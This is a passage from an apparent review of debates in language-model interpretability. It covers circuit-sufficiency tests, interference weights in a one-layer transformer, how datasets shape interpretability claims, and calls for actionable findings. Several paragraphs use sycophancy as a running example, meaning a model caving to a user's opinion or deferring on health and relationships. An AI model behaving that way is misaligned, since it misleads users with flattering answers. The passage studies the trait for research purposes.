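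He also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient, and current methods fall far short of the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of progress to measure. An early circuit for a simple language task in a small model involved more than two dozen attention heads. Gao's team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, but only in models they trained to have few connections.

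One commenter replies that full understanding is unattainable even for a single question, because answering it with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer. Backup components make even approximate answers difficult. The commenter still supports much of the ambitious research, partly because it may generalise better to future systems, so the dispute is mainly about how much of it to do.

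The main question about each approach to interpreting dispositions is what it lets someone conclude about untested inputs. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, present the ambitious hope as a description of a network's computation that holds in every context, as source code does for a program. Weights seem a natural place to look because they stay the same from prompt to prompt. However, two components that never interact on real text can still have a large weight between them, which suggests a function that doesn't exist in practice. Turner and colleagues are studying such weights in a one-layer transformer, so a description of this kind for a large chatbot is a long way off.

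Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can already understand most individual neurons, even in very large models, without first untangling them with a sparse autoencoder. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), replies that whether such a claim holds depends on the texts used to support it. An account that fits ordinary documents may fail on jailbreaks, nonsense or patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. The essay proposes as a minimum test that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For sycophancy, that would mean comparing forecasts based on the opinion heads with forecasts from someone who sees only the question and the user's message.

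Some researchers want to judge explanations by the decisions they improve. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask for specific recommendations that are tested against ordinary prompting and fine-tuning. They add that even a partial insight can rule out a hypothesis. For example, the attention heads that carry a user's opinion already exist in Llama before post-training, so changing only the preference data may weaken the mechanism without removing its source. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that comparisons with simpler methods will favor whichever method scores best on the metric, whether or not it produces understanding.

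The two sides agree more about predictions than about aims. Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, and Gao would also count it as progress if a trait explanation correctly predicted that a model would cave on a new topic. But correct predictions support claims only about inputs reasonably similar to those already tested. Another of Gao's readers, a mathematician, asks whether every region of a model's inputs might have a good explanation while no single explanation covers them all. A small example would be a model that defers on health for one reason and on relationships for another. Its developer could monitor and retrain each kind of deference separately, but would have no basis for predicting the model's behavior on a third subject.
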